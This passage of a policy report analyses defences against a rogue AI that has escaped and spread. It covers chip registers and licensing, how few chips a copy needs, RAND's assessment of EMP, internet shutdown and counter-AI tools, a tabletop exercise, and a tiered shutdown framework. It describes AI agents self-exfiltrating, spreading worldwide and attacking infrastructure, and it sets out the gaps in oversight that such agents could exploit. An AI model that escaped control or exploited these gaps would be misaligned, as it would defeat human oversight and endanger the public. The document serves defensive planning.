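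Barnett and colleagues want governments to use this concentration to make a worldwide halt possible. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards, gather them in a few registered data centres and inspect those sites. They could then limit what the chips do or turn them off. The main aim is to stop dangerous AI development, but a register would also help against a rogue deployment, because defenders would know which buildings could be running it and whom to contact there.

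Barnett and colleagues also gave each measure a preliminary rating for how ready it was in 2025. They rated a measure "high" if no technological obstacle remained, "medium" if real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" if no working prototype existed.

| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors | High |
| Inspecting data centres and monitoring them continuously | High |
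| Gathering chips in registered data centres | Medium |
| Chips that verify their own location | Low |
| Limits on use built into the chips | Low |
| Models that run only on particular hardware | Low |
| Monitoring or restricting personal computers | Low |

The measures that rely on sales records and inspectors could begin now, while those that rely on the chips themselves need more development. These assessments cover only the technology. The United States and China face no technical barrier to inspecting each other's data centres, but both governments would have to agree to the inspections.

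A register would also miss chips bought illegally. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips. Barnett and colleagues argue that international tracking should begin soon because delay will make it harder.

A more ambitious idea is to enforce the rules through the chips themselves. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed building security features into AI chips, partly because export controls were not enough by themselves. Under its licensing proposal, a chip would stop working unless the issuer kept renewing its authorisation.

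If chips needed a current licence to run, defenders could stop scattered copies without finding the machines, which would be a major advantage over a register. However, if they didn't know which chips were running the AI, the issuer would have to refuse licences to every chip that might be running it, which would also stop legitimate work on those chips. Copies would also keep running until their licences expired. If licences lasted 30 days and expired on different dates, this would take an average of 15 days after the issuer stopped renewing them. Shorter licences would stop copies sooner but cause more interruptions whenever the renewal system failed.

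Parts of the technology already exist. Fist (2024), quoting Wired, notes that Nvidia's training chips contain secure cryptographic modules. In November 2023, researchers at the Future of Life Institute and the startup Mithril Security showed how an Intel processor's security module could help restrict unauthorised use of a model. If developers could tie a model to particular hardware this way, a thief who copied the weights could not easily run them on other machines.

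Nobody has built a licensing system that could be relied on in an emergency. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) still described one version of such hardware as a proposed technology. According to CNAS, as reported by Axios in September 2026, existing versions would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get around them. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to coordinate so that all of those chips included the mechanism.

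Even if every new chip required a licence from tomorrow, older chips would keep working without one. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, unlicensed chips would make up 30% of capacity after one year, 9% after two and 3% after three, but their number would fall only as they wore out or their owners retired them.

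### How little hardware a copy needs

Three percent of the world's AI chips would still be enough for a very large rogue deployment, because running a model takes much less computing power than training it. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents could run at once on the chips produced from 2025 to 2027. They projected the number of chips from forecasts of memory shipments, then multiplied that by the number of agents each chip could serve.

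Running nonstop, agents based on today's best models would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so this comes to roughly 33 million to 170 million agents. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, the number rises to about 1.9 billion. By these estimates, 10,000 agents using a top model would need at most 0.03% of the capacity, so a government that controlled 99% of the chips could not rule out a deployment of that size.

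In this estimate, however, an agent is one running session, and many sessions can share one copy of the weights. Each separate copy needs enough chips in one place to hold all the weights, even if it serves only one session. Ten thousand separate copies would therefore need much more hardware than 10,000 agents sharing a few copies in large data centres. This makes it expensive to spread copies of the largest models across many places.

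The cost of a given AI ability is falling fast, though. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about $0.30 a question in January 2025 to $0.0004 within 18 months. The decline slows with time, from about 75-fold a year when an ability is new to 4.7-fold two years later.

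These figures measure prices, and a lower price does not always mean a model needs fewer chips. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge extra for a new level of ability until competition brings the price down. Estimates also vary with the benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research that found a 24.5-fold annual price decline on one set of mathematics problems and a 3.23-fold decline on another. Better hardware is having a similar effect. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing capacity could support about 1.8 times as many agents as before.

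Suppose a dangerous ability requires 1,000 chips today, and the number falls as fast as the price. If it falls 13-fold a year, the ability would require about 77 chips after one year and 6 after two. If it falls 3.23-fold a year, it would take more than four years to reach 6. Inspectors could find a cluster of 1,000 expensive chips far more easily than 6 chips in an ordinary server room, so a scheme that covered every dangerous system at the start could lose much of its coverage within a few years.

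Open-weight models make this problem more immediate because anyone can already download them. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models on several measures. If that gap has not widened, a good gaming computer in mid-2027 could run a model that matches the best public models of mid-2026 on those measures. Benchmark scores may overstate the abilities of small models, which could still be worse at long, complicated tasks.

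Larger open models can already carry out serious attacks. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

Barnett and colleagues accept that controlling chips has limits. They hope monitoring can exclude personal computers, but think this might not be possible if advanced models had already spread or dangerous activities needed very little computing power. Most of the plans they reviewed also require limits on who can get powerful models, including restrictions on open release.

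For now, the shortage of chips still helps defenders. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. A rogue AI would have to rent expensive chips or take capacity from paying customers, who would probably notice. Chip controls are therefore most likely to work against a new, very large model whose weights have not spread, and they become less useful as smaller models catch up.

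### Measures that would affect the whole world

If defenders could not find the copies or control the chips, they might consider acting against every computer at once. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025, RAND PEA4361-1) examines three ways to do this: nuclear explosions in space that damage electronics on the ground, a shutdown of the global internet, and AI tools that fight the rogue AI. Vermeer chose them because the United States could conceivably carry them out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. The analysis covers only an AI that is spreading worldwide and likely to cause an imminent catastrophe.

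**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear explosion in space produces a pulse that can damage electronics and power grids. Vermeer lists four assumptions behind using one against an AI:

- The pulse would damage enough equipment. Buildings weaken it, and nobody can know the real effect without causing one.
- The United States would have enough suitable weapons. In Vermeer's illustration, covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions.
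- The damage would hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to survive and keep fighting it.
- Other nuclear powers would not retaliate, even though the explosions would look like a first strike.

Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all four would hold, especially for a worldwide attack. Officials who knew where the AI was running could cut the power to that area with much less damage.

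The aim of shutting down the internet would be to stop copies from spreading further and coordinating with each other. Vermeer found one count of more than 1,000 internet exchanges worldwide and another of more than 1,500. There are also over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Physically disconnecting the exchanges would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and nearly unanimous international agreement. Closing 99% of 1,500 exchanges would still leave 15 working, along with the many private connections that do not use exchanges.

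The busiest internet exchanges carry a disproportionate share of traffic. Losing them would slow communication badly and might cut off whole regions, but Vermeer does not think it would end global connectivity.

The domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, looks more like a chokepoint because it relies on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations. Nine of these organisations have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But the servers have nearly 2,000 instances around the world, and a shutdown would not take full effect immediately. Vermeer also doubts that a capable AI would need domain names as much as people do. Interfering with the systems that direct traffic between networks would be similarly difficult because the United States would need control over most of the largest network companies, many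 of which are based abroad.

Shutting down the internet would cause severe harm, because finance, public safety, industry and the military all depend on it. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, just as blocking Conficker's domain names contained that worm but did not remove it from infected computers. People would then have to remove the AI's copies without using the internet to coordinate.

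Vermeer discusses two speculative kinds of AI tool. One would compete with the rogue AI for computing power, and the other would find and remove it. A tool strong enough to defeat a rogue AI might need similar independence, and its makers could lose control of it too. Its main advantage would be hardware, since defenders could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI might have to "scrounge for resources" on other people's machines. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options.

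Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may not be effective against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that the lack of a reliable response makes it especially important to prevent such a crisis. Vermeer also concludes that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, because one country acting alone at short notice would take large risks and probably fail.

The first conclusion does not cover local measures such as cutting the power to data centres, which Vermeer deliberately left out. Many local shutdowns under an agreed international plan might work better than any of the three options. Vermeer thinks advance planning could make such a response possible, but does not assess how well it would work.

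### An exercise for US officials

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) examines how the US government might respond to a rogue AI that had spread. RAND ran a two-hour exercise, called Robot Insurgency, four times over two months beginning in spring 2025. Participants played the senior officials who advise the president on national security. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

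The exercise had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and begun taking control of factories.

In the first turn, participants' choices depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent China from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. Doing both would have been very hard. They also identified steps that made sense whoever was responsible, including protecting critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning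 how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

The uncertainty about who was responsible was realistic, because neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew at first whose agents had carried out the July 2026 attack.

In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the agents but were unsure how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. All four also considered international cooperation, including with China, vital, and participants suggested setting up a private channel to Beijing in advance.

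Participants wanted to shut down the most dangerous or vulnerable systems without disconnecting everything. They doubted that the government could do this and had no clear list of what to disconnect. Companies that made and operated the machines, including some outside the United States, would have to help. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far.

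Two of the groups also discussed what the public should do. Some participants thought people could help by destroying dangerous machines, while others worried that civilians would destroy equipment needed to end the crisis. Across the exercises, participants mainly asked for faster analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, infrastructure that could withstand an attack, and a detailed response plan.

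In RAND's exercise, people with government experience wanted a targeted shutdown but did not know how to carry one out. That suggests a lack of preparation, but the exercise does not show that a response would fail. RAND had written the scenario in advance, so the agents spread worldwide whatever participants recommended in the first turn, and nobody tested whether the proposed responses would work.

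### Matching the response to the threat

In May 2026, Gruetzemacher proposed a framework that provides part of the missing plan. It overlaps with RAND's work, partly because Gruetzemacher had reviewed Vermeer's paper and Vermeer had helped write the report on the exercise. The three publications agree about how hard a worldwide response would be, but their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

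Gruetzemacher sorts incidents into three classes by how much disruption to critical infrastructure the threat would justify. Each class has one set of measures for an AI that works against people and another for an accident.

| Class | Disruption justified | Against a hostile AI | After an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most about one data centre | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems | Automatic kill switches and required human approval |
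| 1 | Significant limits on infrastructure | Shutdown of networks and computing sites, with international coordination | Emergency shutdowns by regulators and separation of national networks |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdown of power and industrial production | Shutdowns coordinated across many countries |

Most of the steps that Colgan and colleagues describe for a single site belong to Class 0. An internet shutdown would be at least Class 1, and Gruetzemacher mentions an electromagnetic pulse as a possible Class 2 measure.

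A higher class of response is justified when the AI threatens roughly as much damage as the response would cause. Suppose a rogue AI costs a country $1 billion a day, and a three-day network shutdown would cost $30 billion. The shutdown breaks even if it prevents 30 days of damage. If it has a 50% chance of working, it has to prevent 60 days of damage when it succeeds. Gruetzemacher's rule omits this chance of failure, which matters a great deal for measures as uncertain as those Vermeer examined.

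Class 1 measures also require the AI to depend on infrastructure that the authorities can reach. Gruetzemacher warns that this may not be the case if the AI has spread to consumer computers. The authorities might then have to choose between a response that misses many copies and a Class 2 shutdown that could harm billions of people. Gruetzemacher also expects that a single country could not manage a widely spread AI without cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty.

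These measures only contain the AI, and defenders still have to neutralize it before they restore what they turned off. After an accident, this might require only disabling whatever allowed the systems to coordinate. Against a hostile AI with many copies, it could take much longer, and the damage from the shutdown would grow every day. In a typical country, it took about 77 weeks for half of the infections from the Conficker worm to disappear. An emergency cleanup would presumably go faster, but no country could keep its networks off for nearly that long.

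Vermeer considers using AI tools to stop a rogue AI while it is active. Gruetzemacher thinks the tools would be more useful for removing copies after containment, because they could not cut off the AI's power, networks or computers quickly enough to contain it.

Gruetzemacher also recommends preparing societies to survive a shutdown, starting with food supplies and then medicine and backup power. Leaders would be more likely to order a shutdown in time if they knew the harm would be manageable. These preparations would also help in other disasters, so they could be worth the money even if no AI ever escaped.

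The best time to act is during the self-exfiltration window, before an escaped AI has spread. In Gruetzemacher's framework, the difficulty of stopping it depends on how capable it is and how deeply it is established in infrastructure. Many weak copies may therefore be harder to remove than one highly capable system that has just escaped, although each copy can do less. A limited response could still stop the capable system if it came quickly enough.

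Gruetzemacher does not estimate how long this window would last, but the OpenAI incident gives some idea of how slow defenders can be. OpenAI shut down the last known version of the model's family 32 days after the security alert of June 27. It could still do so after that delay because the models were running on its own computers. If an escaped system needed only a week to establish itself elsewhere, a 32-day response would finish 25 days too late. Faster shutdown tools would solve only part of the problem, because 22 of the 32 days passed before OpenAI began stopping the tests.
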